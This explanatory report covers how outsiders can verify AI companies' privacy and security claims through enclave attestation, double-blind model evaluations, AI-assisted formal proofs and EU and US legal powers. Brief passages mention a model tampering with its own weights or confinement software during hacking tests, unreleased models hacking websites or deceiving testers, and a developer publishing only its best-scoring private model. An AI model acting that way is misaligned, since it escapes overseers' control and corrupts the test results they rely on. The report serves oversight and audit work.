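Google's role in the attestation is probably the most serious gap, because it undermines the usual argument that cheating would take two companies. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. A dishonest Google could in principle have approved a false report without help from Intel or NVIDIA. As the host, it also had the physical access that attacks like TEE.fail require.

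Isaac and colleagues say that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but they mention none of these gaps. The paper discloses more, but people from all five participating organisations wrote it, so it isn't an independent assessment. OpenMined also says Google was an early funder of PySyft.

The pilots protected AVERI against accidental contamination, such as a forgotten log ending up in a training set, far better than a promise not to log would have. Someone at Google would have had to write code to smuggle out the prompts or falsify the attestation. The pilots offered much less protection against a company determined to cheat, so AVERI's concessions matter more if that was what it feared. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies, whose prompts may contain secrets worth stealing. Those evaluators would have good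 reason to insist on another company's cloud and to verify the chip makers' signatures themselves.

### The 2024 pilot and the time people need

An earlier pilot came closer to that arrangement. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which OpenMined carried out in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations, so neither the evaluator nor the model's owner controlled the host or the verifier.

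But neither side put a real secret in the enclave. The test used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The evaluator could also see the model's whole architecture (how its parts fit together), which companies normally keep secret. The 2026 pilots protected real secrets but relied on Google for more of the checking.

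The 2024 team also timed the work. Agreeing on and running the test, which put five questions to a model that anyone could download, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

The 2026 pilots had the same bottleneck. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review, not computing, now limit double-blind evaluation, although they don't say how long either took. Evaluators also need the company's consent unless they have a legal right to test.

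Participants in 2024 asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser, and Trask and colleagues have made that their long-term goal. With a padlock, evaluators wouldn't have to compare hashes, but someone would still have to review the code behind it. That review would take the least work if many evaluations used the same approved software and changed only the weights and the questions. Sharing software this way requires developers to stop relying on proprietary functions that outsiders can't inspect.

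### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes a design that needs less mutual code review. The auditor can share its test with a regulator but not with the company. The enclave runs the model and the test in a sandbox so that neither can interfere with the measurements. It releases only one combined result, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test, as in LAMINATOR. If the result is a percentage with two decimal places, it has 10,001 possible values, or about 13 bits of information. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up at least 32 billion bits even when heavily compressed, so a malicious test could smuggle out almost none of it. However, the auditor gets only a score, whereas AVERI's staff could read the answers and might notice a problem that the test wasn't designed to measure.

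The enclave publishes the signed result in a transparency log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that it has loaded the same model and signs each answer together with the audit result. The 2026 pilots had no published equivalent. AVERI's findings apply to the weights that Google loaded that day, and Gemini's customers cannot confirm that they get the same weights. The software may also differ, since the pilot used an NVIDIA chip and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* says the company trained the model on its own TPU chips. AVERI could do a rough check by sending AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and the ordinary API. Because answers vary at random, AVERI would have to compare how often each version misbehaves.

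Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran the model on ordinary processors (CPUs). They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered summarising, general knowledge and toxic language. To save memory, they stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, except in the GPU comparison. The last row of the table gives the estimated time one machine would need to generate 12,000 answers of 200 tokens each, roughly what an official AILuminate test might require.

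| | Enclave on CPU | Ordinary CPU server | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Time for 12,000 answers | 15 days | 14 days | 3.3 hours |

By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU. They report 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary CPU server with the GPU. They correctly report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the CPU server.

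Even so, 12,000 answers would cost only about $140, and ten enclaves in parallel could finish in a day and a half. Memory is the tighter limit, because a leading company's model would not fit in an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with a confidential GPU. The slowdowns Schambach and colleagues measured on an H200 suggest the overhead could fall further.

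Compression causes another problem, because the company may have the enclave test a compressed model and then offer customers the full one. The enclave can compress the model itself and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the full model's on a GPU, although other settings also differed.

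Amazon makes the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud, so the prototype depends on a single company, much as the Google pilots did. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' enclaves. That makes a false result harder to produce but puts the secrets in more places. Suppose each of three platforms has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others. Then

`chance that all three give false results = 0.05^3 ≈ 0.01%`

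`chance that at least one leaks = 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%`

An auditor with public questions and a public model should therefore use all three platforms. An auditor with secret questions may prefer to use only the most secure one. Computing on fully encrypted data would avoid the need to trust any chip maker, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers it several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models.

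### What a secret test can establish

Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from learning them in advance, but it doesn't make them good questions. MLCommons warns that a model with a good result on its AILuminate test isn't necessarily safe, because the result means only that the test found no critical weaknesses. It also says that scores vary considerably, partly because the prompts are a small sample of everything a user might ask. Small samples also affect the Cambridge prototype, where the difference between 2.4% and 2.6% toxic answers is one answer in 500.

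A company can run a secret test many times and publish only the best result, as it can with Imamura's audits of secret code. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, then published the top scorer. Double-blind evaluation doesn't prevent this unless the evaluator limits the number of attempts or publishes all of them. A transparency log like the one in Attestable Audits would help, as long as the company can't cut off the enclave's connection to the log when it expects a bad result.

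### Models that fill many chips

The H100 in AVERI's test has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need 13 H100s to hold its weights. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still wrote that confidential GPUs could not work in groups. Trask and colleagues say their next milestone is to run double-blind evaluations on clusters of H100 or newer B200 chips, with encrypted connections between the chips.

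Encryption hides what the chips send each other but not when they send it. The 2024 paper warned that these timings could reveal proprietary details of a model, such as how its developer has divided it up. Researchers still had to find a defence at the time. The two sides would also need a way to schedule a large test, follow its progress and share the cost of the chips.

Hiding the architecture matters more for a company's best model. Trask and colleagues hope to do this with deferred execution, in which the evaluator writes instructions for a model they can't see and the enclave later runs them on the real model. This might also allow tests of a model's internal activity, which currently require direct access to the weights. But results from inside a model reveal more about it than ordinary answers, so the developer would have to review them more carefully, and review is already the slowest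 part.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test a very capable model's hacking skills. They write that if the model tampered with its own weights or the software that confines it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. Ordinary attestation can miss changes made after loading, so the enclave would have to keep measuring itself during the test, using a program the model couldn't alter.

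## Who holds the code, computing power and skill needed to check?

AVERI needed only one machine with one GPU to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Legal agreements and code review slow such projects far more than a shortage of chips does. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues expected computing power to matter more in determining who can verify a claim. One of their examples was an academic who wants to study large AI systems impartially but lacks industry's computers. How well their premise holds depends on the claim being checked.

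### What the checks cost

A phone can check an attestation's signature in a fraction of a second, and phones already do this before they send requests to Apple's or Meta's enclaves. Checking a live service takes a little longer because the computer has to request the server's evidence. Of the eleven checks that returned evidence in the May 2026 snapshot of *Is private inference real yet?*, nine took about 2 to 6 seconds and the slowest took 66. The registry publishes its code, so anyone with a laptop can repeat the checks. Rebuilding a server's software is more work, but an ordinary computer should be able to do it within hours if the company has published the source and the build is reproducible.

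Testing a model takes more power. Suppose the hospital suspects that its provider has swapped in a cheaper model, and that the promised model has public weights. The hospital can rent an enclave with a confidential GPU, run the promised model there and compare its answers with the provider's. With 10,000 test prompts of 2,000 tokens each, including the answers, and a speed of 1,000 tokens a second, the test takes

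`10,000 × 2,000 / 1,000 = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours`

At an assumed rent of $5 an hour, that comes to about $28. If the model filled 16 GPUs and ran at the same speed, the test would cost about $440. Schnabl and colleagues measured 1.84 tokens a second in an enclave without a GPU. At that speed, a single machine would need about four months, and the test would cost $1,160 at their prices.

Claims about training are much harder to test this way. If a company says it never trained a model on customers' prompts, the most direct test would be to repeat the training with the declared data and see whether the same model comes out. A common rule of thumb estimates the work as six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data, that gives

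`6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations`

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 83 million hours to repeat the training, which would cost more than $400 million at the same assumed rent. Large buyers pay less per hour, but hardly any outsider could afford it. The outsider would also need the company's data and training code. Even then, the new weights might not match the company's, because large groups of chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding errors build up.

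The 2020 premise holds for training and, to a lesser extent, for large tests of very large models, but not for most of what a hospital wants to know about its prompts. A university could not tell whether OpenAI's servers log those prompts, however many GPUs it had, because it can't read the servers' code.

### Public computing programmes

Governments have since started paying for researchers' computing, as Brundage and colleagues recommended. The largest American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) puts the centre's award at $35 million over five years.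 NSF is also starting a $100 million programme that will initially support ten regional computing hubs (Bennet, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, 2026).

Much of NAIRR's computing comes from companies. NSF lists $24 million worth of time on NVIDIA's cloud and $20 million in credits for Microsoft's. NSF also says that Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, pledged one million hours on H100 GPUs. That would cover 180,000 runs of the hospital's test but only about 1.2% of the hypothetical training run.

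H100s have a confidential mode, but NSF doesn't list confidential GPUs among the resources researchers can request. The machine's operator has to switch the mode on, and the main processor has to support it, so a researcher who wants to study attestation would have to ask each operator. One branch of the programme, NAIRR Secure, explores privacy-preserving computing for research on restricted data such as health records. It is meant to protect the data researchers use, not to help them check AI companies.

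Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's AI Factories also offer researchers time on public supercomputers. Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol, pairs NVIDIA's GPUs with NVIDIA's own CPUs, so researchers can't use it to reproduce a service that relies on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The European sites have a mixture of hardware, so a researcher would have to ask each one what it has.

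Shared supercomputers are also unsuitable for testing chips, because no operator lets visitors open the servers or replace the firmware. TEE.fail needed only cheap equipment apart from the servers, but those had to be ones the team could take apart. For that kind of work, a small grant to buy servers would probably be more useful than a million GPU hours.

Some of the donors are companies that researchers might want to check. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects including AI safety and evaluations, and Anthropic offered access to Claude to ten researchers working on climate change. A researcher with credits can test how a model behaves, but sees no more of the servers than any other customer. Someone who depends on the credits may also hesitate to publish a result that would embarrass the donor.

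### What each actor can check

Ordinary users can check almost nothing by hand, but their phones can check signatures and compare measurements for them. Most users would need a researcher's help to match an exported WhatsApp report to the public log, and far more help to find out what the logged program does.

A business customer can do more. The hospital can run its own verifier, refuse to send prompts when a check fails, plant fake secrets, and demand audit reports before it signs a contract. Its staff probably can't read a model server's source code, so it has to hire someone who can. A large bank may already have such people, and it may be important enough that the provider will negotiate with it. Neither the hospital nor the bank can check code that the provider keeps secret, or see how the provider treats other customers.

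Independent researchers can read public code, rebuild it, watch the logs and open ordinary customer accounts. This is how they found several of the weaknesses in NEAR AI's, Phala's and Venice's systems. They need a company's help to examine files stored only on its servers, and its permission to try breaking into its systems.

If the client agrees, paid auditors can see more than any other outsider, including secret code and live settings. They are the only private outsiders who can regularly test a claim about a closed system. But the client decides which version they examine and for how long, and often whether anyone else may read the result.

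Academics overlap with independent researchers, but academics have laboratories, students and enough time to spend a year on one processor, so they are the main outside testers of chips. They can test any server they can buy and any model they can download, which excludes Apple's servers and the leading companies' models.

Only the chip maker can rebuild its secret firmware and say for certain which keys it has certified. Intel or AMD could therefore confirm that a disputed report came from a real chip, although TEE.fail showed that a real key can sign a false report. Neither company knows what an AI company's program does with prompts unless someone shows it the code.

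Cloud providers can check things a signature can't show, such as where a server is, who opened it and which parts technicians replaced. They can also inspect the host's software and compare it with what they installed. If the AI company agrees, the provider can read the enclave's code and help compile it, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose for protecting model weights. But a working enclave prevents the provider from seeing what happens to a particular prompt.

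Government institutes can hire specialists, pay for computing and keep a company's secrets in ways that volunteers can't. The British and Singaporean AI institutes have taken part in enclave-based tests, though both tests depended on voluntary cooperation. An institute without legal powers has roughly the same access as a paid auditor but doesn't depend on the company for income.

| Actor | Evidence | Code | Computing power | Skill | Permission |
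|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | What the app shows or exports | Public code | Enough to check signatures | Rarely | Own account |
| Business customers | Attestations from the servers they use, audit reports | Public code, and more if the contract allows | Enough for rebuilds and most tests | Some large firms | Own account and contract |
| Independent researchers | Public attestations and logs | Public code and binaries | Enough for rebuilds and small tests | Yes, mostly in software | Public material, bounty rules |
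| Paid auditors | Whatever the client opens to them | Secret code, if the client agrees | Own or the client's | Yes | The client's, for an agreed scope |
| Academics | Public evidence and their own experiments | Public code and binaries | Enough for open models, not for frontier training | Yes, including in hardware | Own equipment, bounty rules |
| Chip makers | Chip designs, certificates, reports of stolen keys | Own firmware | Ample | Yes, in their own chips | Own products |
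| Cloud providers | Records of the building and the host machines | Host software, and the enclave's if the AI company agrees | Ample | Yes | Own data centres, within customers' contracts |
| Government institutes | What companies share | What companies share | Varies by country | Varies by country | Agreement, or legal powers where they exist |

The computing power column has the fewest serious gaps. The gaps in the evidence and code columns mostly result from the AI company's choices, so the company could close many of them for everyone at once by publishing more.

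### Who pays for the skill

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, as when Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing. An auditing firm has a reputation to protect, but it also wants repeat business. The client's choice of scope may matter more than any pressure on the findings, because an honest audit of the enclave's software can leave out a monitoring dashboard that an attacker could use to get in.

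Smaller providers seldom pay anyone to check their claims. Miller knows of only one professional audit and no bug bounties for private inference. Volunteers do some of the checking for their own reasons. For example, the company teemoon sells an app that depends on NEAR AI, so it has a commercial interest in whether NEAR AI's servers are secure. Volunteers can stop at any time because they have no contract with the provider that obliges them to continue.

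Bounties wouldn't solve the whole problem either. A researcher can earn a large reward for finding a way to run code on Apple's servers, but nothing for spending a month on the same code without finding a flaw. This encourages people to look for spectacular flaws, but gives them little reason to read each weekly release of a program that probably hasn't changed much.

Customers could pay for that routine work themselves, but each would rather let another customer pay, since the result helps all of them. If a thousand hospitals that use the same service split the bill for a $200,000 audit, each would pay $200. An industry association could collect the money and choose the auditor. The large US banks that negotiated with Anthropic through the Analysis and Resilience Center have already done something similar with their security requirements.

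### Delegating the check

Sharing a reviewer saves even more work when software changes often. If a provider releases a new version every week and a careful review takes two days, one reviewer needs about 100 working days a year. If a thousand hospitals each reviewed every version themselves, they would need about 100,000 days in total.

The hospital can delegate the code review to a trusted reviewer, who reads each release and signs its measurement if the code is acceptable. The hospital's software then refuses to connect to any server whose measurement lacks that signature. The strict client for NEAR AI comes close to this. The hospital still has to choose the reviewer and the software, and neither should come from the provider. The hospital could also require signatures from two reviewers who use different methods, since four similar reviews of Venice's code all missed the same flaw.

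Delegating the checks to an AI agent fails if the agent doesn't know what to check. Venice publishes a "skill", a set of instructions for AI agents on using its service. According to the registry *Is private inference real yet?*, the skill gives the wrong name for the encryption method, links to a page that doesn't exist and leaves out all the standard verification steps. The registry calls this a "backdoor by inattention", because an agent that follows the skill trusts whatever key it receives on the first connection, while the user might reasonably assume that the agent has checked the enclave.

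Relying on the registry is also a form of delegation, and the registry discloses what its automated tests can't cover. They can confirm that a key belongs to an enclave, but not who controls updates, whether the operator has a hidden way in, or where the key service got its root key. The verdicts on providers draw on separate reviews for questions like these, so a hospital that relies only on the green ticks leaves the harder questions unchecked.

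### What AI changes

AI is reducing the human work needed for skilled review. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to audit the Miden VM, a new system for producing zero-knowledge proofs that had almost no tools for developers. Over six months, AI agents built the missing tools, including one that turns compiled code back into a readable form and a mathematical model of how the system runs programs. The tools found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. The agents also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about the system's core library.

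zkSecurity, the firm that audited dstack, uses its own AI auditor. In July 2026 the firm reported a critical flaw that this auditor had found in another zero-knowledge system. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) stress in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that the AI produced only a candidate finding. People then confirmed that an attacker could exploit the flaw, worked out which projects it affected and told the developers. In this case the AI's detailed report and working demonstration made the first human check very quick.

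Small teams can now attempt to verify very large programs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents tested each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November the two researchers had covered 16% of CPython and collected 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the program or corrupt its memory. Much of the software that serves AI models, including vLLM, is written largely in Python, so a flaw in CPython can undermine an enclave used for private inference even if the enclave's own code is sound.

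Formal proof used to take far too much work for this kind of project. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, a C compiler proven correct, took about 3 person-years. Proving seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of code.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as a defence that has become necessary because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software. The team started from existing fuzz tests and turned each one into a mathematical statement about the compiled program P, roughly:

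`for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P(x) ends without a crash`

Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified it. The proof covers all possible inputs up to the size limit, of which a fuzz test can try only some. The team did this for 239 tests in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

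OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion. Nobody could read either amount, but Rocq checks every step mechanically, so an outsider who has the proof can rerun the check without reading it or trusting Claude or Anthropic. An ordinary AI review doesn't have this advantage. If the hospital asked Claude to review Anthropic's code and Claude found nothing wrong, the hospital would be relying on a product of the company it was trying to check.

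Anthropic has invited others to verify the results and is publishing part of the material, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired version, so it doesn't help a company that still runs the old one.

The proofs are about compiled programs, so similar proofs could eventually help outsiders check services like Apple's, which give them the binaries but only some of the source code. However, the 123 libraries had public source code, and a full model server is far larger than 18,000 instructions.

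### What a machine-checked proof leaves out

The statement that Claude proved covers crashes and memory errors, not where data goes, so a program that sends a copy of every prompt to the company's archive could satisfy it. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a simplified model of Linux, but AI services run many threads at once on Intel or AMD processors and send most of the work to GPUs.

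Accidental logging is a logic bug, meaning the program runs smoothly but breaks a rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools rarely detect such bugs because nothing visibly fails. It compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. That is encouraging for a hospital's consultant with a modest budget, but the code may still contain bugs even if a search finds none.

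A proof can rule out logging, as Kang's lab showed for small models. For a larger system, AI may write most of the proof, and the difficult part is then stating the right property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes that a proof checker can't catch. Tolmach and Klaus's employer sells formal verification, so they have a stake in the subject, but their examples are concrete.

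The first mistake is a mathematical model that doesn't match the program. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database, and it essentially gave a textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions written by leading AI models scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code. Andrews and Zhang's tests against the real Python code guard against such mismatches, though tests can miss rare cases. Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of the problem by working on the compiled program instead of an AI's description of the source, but they still needed accurate models of the processor and of Linux.

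The other mistake is to produce a statement that is true but useless. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI had to formalise a deliberately false claim: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The AI added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

The same thing could happen with a privacy promise. An AI company might prove the following statement about its server:

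`if log_prompts = false, then no prompt is written to disk`

Even if the proof is flawless, the hospital's prompts could still end up on a disk, because the server runs with `log_prompts = true`. With the right setting, the program could still send prompts over the network without violating the statement it was proved to satisfy. Noticing either gap requires no supercomputer and little mathematics, but someone who knows what the company promised the hospital has to read the statement, compare it with the server's attested configuration and ask where else a prompt could go.

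## Who can require a company to hand over the evidence?

The hospital's expert can't read that statement until the company provides it, along with the proof and the server's attested configuration. Most companies are free to refuse. They decide which files their servers measure, which binaries and logs outsiders can download, and which parts of the system an auditor examines. An outsider who wants more has to persuade the company or find someone with the legal power to compel it.

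### Contracts

A customer's best chance to demand evidence is before it signs a contract. Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives a hospital some of what it needs. The hospital must have a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. That contract must require the company to provide all the information needed to show that it complies, and to allow audits and inspections by the hospital or an auditor the hospital chooses. The Digital Operational Resilience Act gives EU banks stronger rights. Their contracts for critical computing services must give the bank and its supervisors unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit.

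An American hospital has less power to demand evidence. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a supplier to open its records on patient data to the federal health department, but not to the hospital.

None of these laws mentions attestation. A European hospital could argue that "all information" includes the reference values and source code for the program that handles its patients' data. The provider would probably reply that its SOC 2 report is enough, and few hospitals would go to court over it. The hospital would be safer with a contract that spells out the details, for example by requiring the provider to supply reference values for every release and let a named expert read the code in confidence.

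What the hospital learns this way usually stays between the two parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AI developers typically give outsiders confidential information under custom contracts whose terms rarely become public. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

### The European Union's regulators

In the EU, different regulators are responsible for the two kinds of claim. Promises about prompts fall mainly to the national data protection authorities, which can demand any information they need for their work and inspect a company's premises and equipment. The AI Act covers the security of model weights and requires companies to protect the most capable general-purpose models, and the buildings and machines that house them, against attack.

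The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide these models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it could only engage with them informally until August 2, 2026, but can now compel them to cooperate. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, a provider must hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it complies with the Act. It risks a fine if its answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. If the documents aren't enough, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and to request access to the model, including its source code. The Office can also evaluate models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

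Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and to have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. None of the private auditors described so far has had comparable rights.

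The regulation doesn't list attestation among the possible forms of access, but a regulator would have good reason to ask for it. Together with a reproducible build, attestation would let the Commission's experts check whether the servers that customers use are running the code the experts read.

The Commission may also order a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the Commission's evaluators do. But it can't easily check whether the provider obeyed, which is the same problem AVERI had with Google. A double-blind evaluation in an enclave would give the Commission better evidence than the provider's assurance.

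The public will see little of this evidence because the Commission and its experts must keep business secrets confidential. A hospital might learn that the Commission had fined its provider, but probably not which log files the experts found.

Finding those experts may be difficult too. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the firms that know these systems best learned about them by working for AI companies, as Trail of Bits did for Meta and NCC Group did for Google. The AI Office also needs skilled staff of its own. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's security rules for advanced models recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

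### The code of practice

Those rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The chapter is the only legal instrument discussed here that explicitly calls for attested enclaves. Companies that sign it agree to protect weights in use by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate", with attested hardware. The words "as appropriate" give companies a lot of discretion, and they may use a different safeguard if it achieves the same objective and they justify the choice to the AI Office.

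To account for copies outside the enclave, companies must also keep an internal register of every device and location where they store the weights. An inspector can compare the register with what is in the data centre.

The code also bars a company from storing or analysing the prompts and answers from an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission, a rule that would have mattered to AVERI. The rule does not require the company to prove that it complied.

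By the time a company releases a model, it normally has to give the AI Office a report describing its security measures and the attackers they are meant to stop. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It should include any outside security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive details removed. Companies can decline to sign the code, and the European Commission doesn't treat following it as conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

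### California and New York

American states have relied more on requiring companies to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any of these developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. METR (2025) has drafted a template that combines requirements from SB 53 and the EU code.

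The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about whether the company follows its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

The attorney general could sue a company that falsely wrote in its framework that two people must approve every access to the weights. A false promise about prompts would normally fall outside SB 53, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Californians would have to rely on the state's privacy and consumer laws instead.

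Laws against false statements can also encourage companies to be vague. A single log entry could disprove the statement "every server that decrypts the weights has passed attestation," but "we use industry-leading protections" is nearly impossible to disprove. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against the first statement, even though it is much more useful to outsiders. SB 53 requires neither attestation nor an outside audit.

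New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Penalties, including for false statements, go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A permanent office could develop the expertise to question a company's security claims, but only if the state hires people who can understand the evidence.

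### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it can look into companies' promises about privacy and security. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but wouldn't discuss the investigation further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

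Twelve days later, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Curi also reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the FTC may have little interest in whether a server logs prompts. But collecting marketing materials as well as internal records lets it compare what a company told customers with what the company did. It made this kind of comparison in 2020, when it accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given Zoom access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled and had to let an independent assessor review its security every two years. An AI company that advertised "private inference" while running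 its enclaves in developer mode could face a similar complaint.

The demands aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they mention attestation. Companies' answers also normally stay confidential unless the FTC brings a case. Political considerations could influence whom the FTC chooses to investigate. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi considers the demands for testimony consistent with that warning.

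| Lever | Who receives the evidence | What the public sees | Does it mention hardware evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's contract | The customer or its auditor | Usually nothing | Only if the customer negotiates it |
| GDPR | National data protection authority | Published decisions | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission and its experts | Little beyond the outcome | Not in its rules on access |
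| EU code of practice | AI Office | At most a summary | Yes, for model weights, "as appropriate" |
| SB 53 | Everyone, apart from redacted parts | The published framework | No |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Everyone, apart from redacted parts, and a state office | The published framework and annual reports | No |
| FTC demands | FTC | Nothing unless it brings a case | Unknown |

### How deep an audit goes

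Even when a regulator or customer can insist on an audit, that audit could range from three weeks of API access to several years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by AVERI and its co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 proposals for verifiable claims.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
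|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in parts they didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, plus any system or decision they want to examine | Several million dollars a year | Tampered hardware, or collusion between several parties |
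| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year | New methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit might therefore find that a careless engineer had left prompt logging on, but would be much less likely to catch a company that had hidden a second log.

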